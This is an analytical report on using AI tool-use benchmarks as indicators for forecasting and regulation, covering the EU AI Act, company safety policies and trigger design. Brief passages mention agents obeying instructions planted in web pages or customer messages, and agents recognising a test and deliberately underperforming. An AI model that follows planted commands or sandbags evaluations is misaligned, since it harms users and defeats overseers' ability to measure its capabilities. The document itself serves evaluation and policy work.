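|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A model makes one valid call to a tool it has not seen before | Yes | Almost none | Copy the example in the tool's description |
| B | An agent passes 90% of new tasks that meet the four-part definition of sophisticated tool use, each five times out of five | Yes, with a good scorer | Moderate | Tune the harness to one simulated company |
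| C | An agent completes jobs that take a professional several days, in unfamiliar software and without help, and clients accept nine in ten | No | High | Choose only jobs that the agent can check itself |

Models met wording A years ago. It is also a poor proxy for sophisticated tool use, because a model can produce a valid call and still be unable to use the result, whereas a new employee who fills in a complicated form correctly probably understands what the form is for.

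Wording B is much better, and an evaluator could test it next month. Agents don't appear to have reached it. On ThinkingBox, whose business tasks are similar though they may not all meet the definition, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, so it couldn't have passed 90% of the tasks five times in a row. Newer models may be closer. But the 90% threshold is arbitrary, and an agent could cross it by improving from 89% to 91% without changing much, so Wording B works best as a point on a scale.

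Wording C comes closest to Newman's intent, but it needs several additions. "Several days" has to mean how long the work would take a person, because an agent can spend six days on a project and achieve little. The evaluator should draw the jobs at random before any agent tries them, include jobs with no automatic test and count every failure. The software should be new or private. "Without help" also needs a strict definition, because the agent that published the iPhone app succeeded after one manual intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable.

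Testing wording C would be expensive. Even if clients accepted every job, it would take 29 jobs to show with 95% confidence that the true acceptance rate is at least 90%. The closest published result is probably Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. That is well below 90%, and the jobs were shorter than those in wording C and didn't have to involve unfamiliar software.

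Newman also suggested a customer service role in which an AI decides when to give refunds, with no more supervision than human staff receive. Customers could try to trick the agent with false claims or hidden instructions, a challenge that wording C doesn't include. A company using an agent this way would be relying on its judgement and security as well as its ability to make the right tool calls.

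Of the three wordings, only C describes a change that would count as a distinct step. Today, someone usually has to prepare an agent for each application by writing tool descriptions, building checks and fixing awkward cases. An agent that met wording C could start on new software much as a competent contractor does. Progress toward such an agent might still be gradual, and companies would need time to make use of it.

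It is disputed whether general training can prepare agents for work inside real organisations. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra raises the possibility that skills will transfer from areas where training data is easy to collect to areas where it isn't. Narayanan expects agents to learn many unusual cases only by doing real tasks inside those organisations, which would slow their progress. The CoreCraft training experiment slightly favours Cotra's view, since practice in one simulated shop also improved a model's performance on Toolathlon's mostly unrelated tasks. A stronger test would compare how well an agent uses a company's private software on its first day and after a month of practice.

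## Judge its use as an indicator for forecasts and policy

Tool use can be a useful indicator without being a distinct step in capability. It only has to be measurable in the same way each time and have a known link to something people care about. Forecasters have been watching such indicators since early 2025, and several laws and company policies now mention tools or agent tests.

### Newman's signs of fast progress

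Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) describes a slow path and a fast path to AGI, which he defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, most agents disappoint, and commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. On the fast path, the "Year of the Agent" is 2026, although Newman had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years even on this path. He listed nine signs the public could watch for, and expected "more or less all of them" to show major progress in 2026 if the world was on the fast path.

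| Newman's sign | Situation in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving and spreads beyond mathematics, science and code | METR's 50% horizon on checkable tasks rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours, but agents still do poor open-ended research | Half arrived |
| AI breaks out of the chat window | Agents search company files, query databases and edit documents | Arrived |
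| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists trickery | Claude still sometimes obeys commands that attackers plant in web pages | Too vague to score |
| Many people use agents that work for hours in open environments | Agents are ordinary products, though "many" has no number | Mostly arrived |
| People give AI longer and longer tasks | OpenAI's researchers give agents tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | Arrived, at least in AI companies |
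| AI adapts to a workplace as a new hire would, so adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Not yet |
| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably by the end of 2025 | Developers rarely publish the size of their models | Too vague to score |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Spending has continued to rise steeply | Arrived |
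| At least one breakthrough a year matches the first reasoning models | Nobody has an agreed way to count breakthroughs | Too vague to score |

The signs about agents worked well as indicators. Newman's example of an AI leaving the chat window was a request to draft a marketing campaign. The AI would have to find the product details, brand guidelines and past campaign results itself. Current agents can attempt that, and the slow path's prediction about agents now looks wrong.

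The list is less useful for judging how close AGI is. Newman wrote that a shortfall in one or two respects might not matter, but that slow progress on several signs would be strong evidence that AGI was not near. With four signs more or less present, one half present, one absent and three impossible to score, both people who think AGI is near and people who don't could cite the list as support.

Even the sign about longer tasks is ambiguous. Newman seems to have meant the agent's running time, since he expected users to find "the wait and cost" worthwhile, while OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need. A faster agent shortens the wait, so someone tracking running time could record a decline while agents were improving.

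Newman could have avoided most of these problems with more precise wording. A prediction that agents would complete half of a fixed set of eight-hour tasks by December 2026 would have been clearly right or wrong. But it would also have been narrower, and if the tasks were badly chosen, the result would have been unimportant.

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders could observe the speedup. Forecasters have since tried to estimate it.

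### Three inputs to one forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model estimated the date from METR's time horizons. In mid-2026 the group added two inputs, uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) and the leading AI company's revenue.

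The group had found two problems with time horizons. It didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and its critics disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards. The forecast date depends heavily on the horizon required. If horizons start at 27 hours and double every 3.6 months, they reach a working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 22 months.

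The finish line for uplift is clearer. The group's simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is $U_0$ now, the excess doubles every $d$ months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to uplift $U_A$, the wait in months is

$$d \times \log_2 \frac{U_A - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

One of the group's forecasters estimates that uplift is 2 now, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20. The wait is then $5 \times \log_2 19$, or about 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

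| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 months |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the forecaster's rough lower bound | 44 months |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by less than four months, but uncertainty about today's uplift shifts it by years. The lower bound on uplift comes from a METR study that probably underestimated it, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The staff survey probably overestimated it, since people tend to be optimistic about their own productivity. Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what the forecasters want to know, but it is much harder to measure.

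Revenue is the easiest of the three to observe. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The group also still has to guess what revenue an Automated Coder would bring.

The three methods gave the forecaster nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for regulation or a deliberate pause.

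None of the three inputs is a direct test of tool use. METR's horizons come closest, since agents complete those tasks with tools. A tool-use score would be worth adding to a forecasting model like this if it improved predictions of uplift for companies or AI models that weren't used to fit it. Until someone shows that, forecasters should use the score to help explain the other inputs. For example, if uplift stopped growing while benchmark scores kept rising, tests of error recovery might help explain why.

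### How EU law refers to tools

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could affect the EU as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" according to appropriate technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

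Tools are relevant to the second route. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the full text. Alongside the model's size, training data and number of users, the European Commission has to consider benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In its guidance on agents, the Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

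The annex does not specify a test or a score. It also refers to the tools a model can access, not how well it uses them. Access is easier for a regulator to check than skill, but a developer can change access without changing the model.

The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to the rules. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by its research centre, includes a proposal to combine scores from several tests into one measure of general capability. The suggested tests include MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. These cover knowledge, science, mathematics and short programming problems, and none tests an agent. HumanEval would be an especially poor choice today because at least one model has memorised nearly all of it.

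Pressure to replace the computing threshold may grow. The experts who led work on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice warn, in a statement on Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, that the threshold may soon cover too many models. They suggest exploring thresholds based on capability.

That code gives tool use a clearer role. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. It lists the ability to use tools, including computer use, as a possible source of systemic risk, and lists access to tools separately. Developers who sign the code agree to:

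- define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached;
- estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far;
- run lighter tests at set points during a model's life, such as when it gets more computing power or new tools;
- match the harness and tools that the model's users, and people who might misuse it, are likely to have;
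- report how they scored each relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs.

These requirements are sensible, but five samples are too few to audit a scorer. At the 18.5% error rate that Vaghasiya and colleagues found, a set of five would contain no scoring errors about 36% of the time. The Commission's AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so routinely.

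The code lets a developer skip independent external evaluation for a particular risk partly on the basis of benchmark scores. The developer's new model must be "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which means, among other conditions, that it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A saturated benchmark would make this condition far too easy to meet. The code specifies state-of-the-art benchmarks, so a regulator could reject a saturated one, but the developer first decides whether a benchmark qualifies.

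Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the code's demands and found that they varied. It recorded methods such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 in weapons-related tests. Pass@5 makes sense for the weapons-related tests because an attacker may need only one success.

### From fixed tests to judgement in company policies

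Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it first studied in 2024 used capability thresholds and committed the company to testing for them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so their wording matters outside the companies.

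Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to keep such a threshold tied to a test. An early version used autonomy tests with "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. By February 2026, it said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, so passing a test of tasks up to eight hours long no longer did much to establish whether a model had reached the threshold.

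Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now defines the threshold by results inside the company. A model crosses it in either of two cases:

1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress doubles in speed, and automation of research is a plausible reason. If training scale and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would mean roughly 81-fold.

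Both cases are much closer to what matters than a pass rate on tool-use tasks. But they are hard to measure, and they come late, because much of the time for preparing safeguards has gone once progress has visibly doubled. The policy states that Anthropic can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question, and that it "may be sensible" to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements. A good tool-use test could provide such a threshold.

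Agent tests have already influenced a decision under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". In August 2026, internal tests of the then unreleased Astra showed large advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that these results, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI didn't require proof that the model had reached that level, which is appropriate when the possible harm is severe. But outsiders can't check how much of the conclusion came from test scores and how much from expert opinion.

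METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, lets a developer start with cheap benchmarks. If a model crosses the threshold set for any one of them, the developer has to evaluate it more fully and take stronger precautions. Agent tests are optional, and the template suggests GAIA (a test of general assistants), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (AI research). A developer that uses agent tests also has to try several harnesses, train the model to use tools and read transcripts for simple failures.

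The template leaves the scores blank, and METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous capabilities. Still, the design suits tool-use tests well. Many dangerous projects would require an agent to complete long chains of dependent calls, so a model that can't do this even with serious help probably can't complete those projects alone. Success is much weaker evidence that a model can complete them, because a model that handles refunds perfectly may be unable to break into a computer. Failure doesn't rule out all danger either, since a model that is bad with tools might still give a human attacker dangerous advice.

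METR also distinguishes two scores that people often confuse. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model would score if it had that capability. The threshold should be well below the indicator, so that the developer has time to investigate.

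### The OECD's levels have no place for tools

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has built indicators for governments that want to compare AI with human abilities. The indicators are nine scales, each with five levels, and level 5 means AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD rates the best systems at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates them at level 2 for problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence.

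Tool use isn't one of the nine scales. An agent doing the refund task would draw on at least language, problem solving and metacognition, and no rating describes how well it combines them. Agents are discussed mainly in comments on the scales for other abilities. The experts put agentic systems at level 2 for metacognition and left the rating of those released in 2025 to the next edition.

The ratings describe AI as of November 2024. The OECD called them beta ratings in *From PISA to AI* and promised an update in early 2026, but the published table still describes the older systems. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares definitions of agents and reports on their uptake, but does not update the ratings.

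The levels need updating, and they would also mislead a minister who read them as a description of chatbots, because each rating belongs to the best system of any kind. Creativity gets level 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. The experts considered language models typical level 2 systems on that scale.

Benchmark makers could copy the OECD's rule that a system gets a level only if it shows most of the described abilities "consistently and reliably", so a single impressive demonstration isn't enough. A tenth scale for tool use could start with single calls and rise to work in unfamiliar software without help. The scale would need an update at least once a year, because two years is longer than most tool-use benchmarks have lasted.

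### Cotra's case for public reporting

Even a good indicator is of little use if only the developer sees it. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so the public learns nothing about stronger models they use internally. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises Ajeya Cotra's proposals for fixing this. She proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have a product to sell.

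Cotra considers benchmarks less important than evidence of real productivity. She would like companies to run randomised trials of their own AI tools. She would also like to know what share of a company's code changes AI both wrote and reviewed, with little human involvement. Company leaders often boast about the share of code that AI writes, but people may still check every line. The share that AI also reviews comes closer to measuring how much authority agents have.

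A government agency could collect these figures in confidence, much as a central bank collects information about banks' risks. Companies would be more willing to share sensitive data, and competitors wouldn't learn from it. Cotra sees the appeal but thinks public disclosure would be more useful. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and she argues that interpreting them requires open scientific discussion. A small agency with few technical staff might interpret the evidence too slowly, and the public might not believe its warning. She compares this to COVID-19, when governments would have struggled to justify restrictions if no one else had seen the infection data.

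An intermediary could instead publish averages for the whole industry. Cotra doubts this would keep companies anonymous, because there are so few leading ones that people could guess whose numbers were whose.

Her argument is persuasive for scores but much less so for test materials. If companies published the tasks and full trajectories, the answers would soon enter training data and the indicator would stop working. In a cybersecurity test, the trajectories could also help attackers. Companies could reasonably publish the score, its interval, the harness and the scoring rules, and give the tasks and trajectories only to an independent evaluator or agency. Outside researchers could then debate how to interpret the scores, and the evaluator or agency could check that they were correct.

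### A trigger set at 80%

Suppose a regulator requires a full safety evaluation for any agent that succeeds on at least 80% of a set of tool-use tasks. One agent truly succeeds 85% of the time, so it should set off the trigger. But the scorer wrongly fails 10% of its successful runs and wrongly passes 5% of its failed ones. The reported score is

$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.7725$$

or 77.25%, and the agent escapes the evaluation. An agent would need a true success rate of about 88% to reach a reported 80%.

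The same error rates can be used to correct the score. If $s$ is the reported score, $f$ the share of successes wrongly failed and $g$ the share of failures wrongly passed, the true success rate is

$$p = \frac{s-g}{1-f-g} = \frac{0.7725-0.05}{0.85} = 0.85$$

Equivalently, the regulator could set the trigger at a reported 73%, the score an agent with a true rate of 80% would get. This works only if someone has measured $f$ and $g$ for the model being tested. If the scorer wrongly failed only 5% of another agent's successes, that agent would score 81.5% with the same 85% success rate and set off the trigger.

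Chance also affects whether the first agent reaches 80%. With 200 randomly drawn tasks and one attempt at each, it would score at least 80% about 98% of the time with a perfect scorer, but about 20% of the time with the faulty one. Adding tasks would lower the 20% figure further, because the reported score would vary less around 77.25%.

Developers also have an interest in the result. If crossing the threshold brings delays and costs, a company benefits from a weak harness, a small budget or a scorer that fails too many runs. If high scores attract customers, it benefits from the opposite choices. By using different harnesses, a company could report a high score to customers and a low one to a regulator without fabricating either. An independent evaluator should therefore run the test, or at least rerun part of it. A score could also be too low because the agent recognised the test and deliberately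 underperformed.

### Specify the indicator

An indicator for policy needs a specification detailed enough for two evaluators to get nearly the same result. The specification below is for an early trigger, which only starts a closer examination. Its numbers are illustrative, and an evaluator should adjust them to the harm in question.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can agents reliably complete long office tasks that change records in several applications? |
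| Tasks | 300 private tasks that meet the four-part definition of sophisticated tool use, drawn at random from a larger pool |
| Harness | One standard harness for the trend, and the best harness found in four weeks of tuning for the trigger |
| Budget | The same token limit for every model, with a sample of tasks at double the limit |
| Reliability level | Five attempts per task. pass@1 sets off the trigger, and the report also gives pass@5 and pass^5 |
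| Scoring | State checks first, then a judge model, with a human audit for each model and a corrected score |
| Error range | A 95% interval that accounts for tasks and scorer errors |
| Schedule | Every three months, including the developer's strongest internal model |
| Renewal rule | A new task set after a year, or as soon as a model passes 85% |
| Decision | If the upper end of the interval reaches 60%, the developer completes a full risk assessment before giving the model wider access |

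Using the upper end of the interval is a precaution. With 300 tasks, the interval extends up to about six points either side of the score before allowing for scorer errors, so the examination would start at an estimated success rate of about 54%. A company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds should instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed its standard. In both cases, the uncertainty should count in favour of whoever a mistake would harm.

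This example uses pass@1 because it's only a general early warning. A requirement for handling refunds should use pass^5, and a trigger for a catastrophic capability should use pass@5.

The specification uses two harnesses, one to keep the trend comparable over time and one to provide the strong elicitation that the trigger needs. Without strong elicitation, a developer could pass as safe because it made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities. If performance on the sample is clearly higher at double the token limit, the evaluator should raise the limit.

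A plan for renewing the tasks is the part most often missing. When the evaluator replaces the tasks, at least three models should attempt both sets, ideally ones with low, middling and high scores. Suppose they score 30%, 50% and 70% on the old set and 15%, 30% and 48% on the new one. The old 60% trigger then corresponds to about 39% on the new tasks. If the models rank differently on the new set, the two sets measure different things and the old trigger can't carry over.

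### One threshold or a tracked trend?

People set a threshold before they know which company or product it will affect, and they commit to acting when it is crossed. Without one, a company that wants to release a model can find a reason to dismiss each quarter's increase. A trend gives earlier notice than a threshold and is less sensitive to constant errors, such as a scorer that marks the same share of every model's successes as failures.

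*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues for a single threshold in place of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It proposes halting when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. The Critical level depends on a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, and the paper objects that about three years' worth of progress could have accumulated by then. It also objects that OpenAI itself judges the acceleration and hasn't defined how to measure it.

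This would be clearer, but the number is harder to measure than it appears. Two months of work is about 333 hours, so timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take over 33,000 hours. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already spanned a factor of about 12, which represents about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A rule to halt at exactly two months could therefore take effect long before or after its author intended. Halting is also a very large step to base on one uncertain estimate.

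A trend can help developers decide how low to set a threshold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly tests and 3.2 between six-monthly ones. If safeguards then take another three months to build, a developer that tests every six months needs a threshold at just over a sixth of the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's older policy used a similar buffer, sixfold in training scale, but in 2024 the company admitted that its methods couldn't support confident predictions across that large an increase.

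Evaluators should track the trend in scores and set a low threshold for starting an investigation. The decision to release or pause should be separate and draw on several kinds of evidence, including tests of the specific danger, uplift trials and what agents have done in real use. If the trend steepens, the next test should come sooner. If the score stalls, the evaluator should check for a saturated benchmark, an outdated harness or deliberate underperformance before concluding that progress has slowed.
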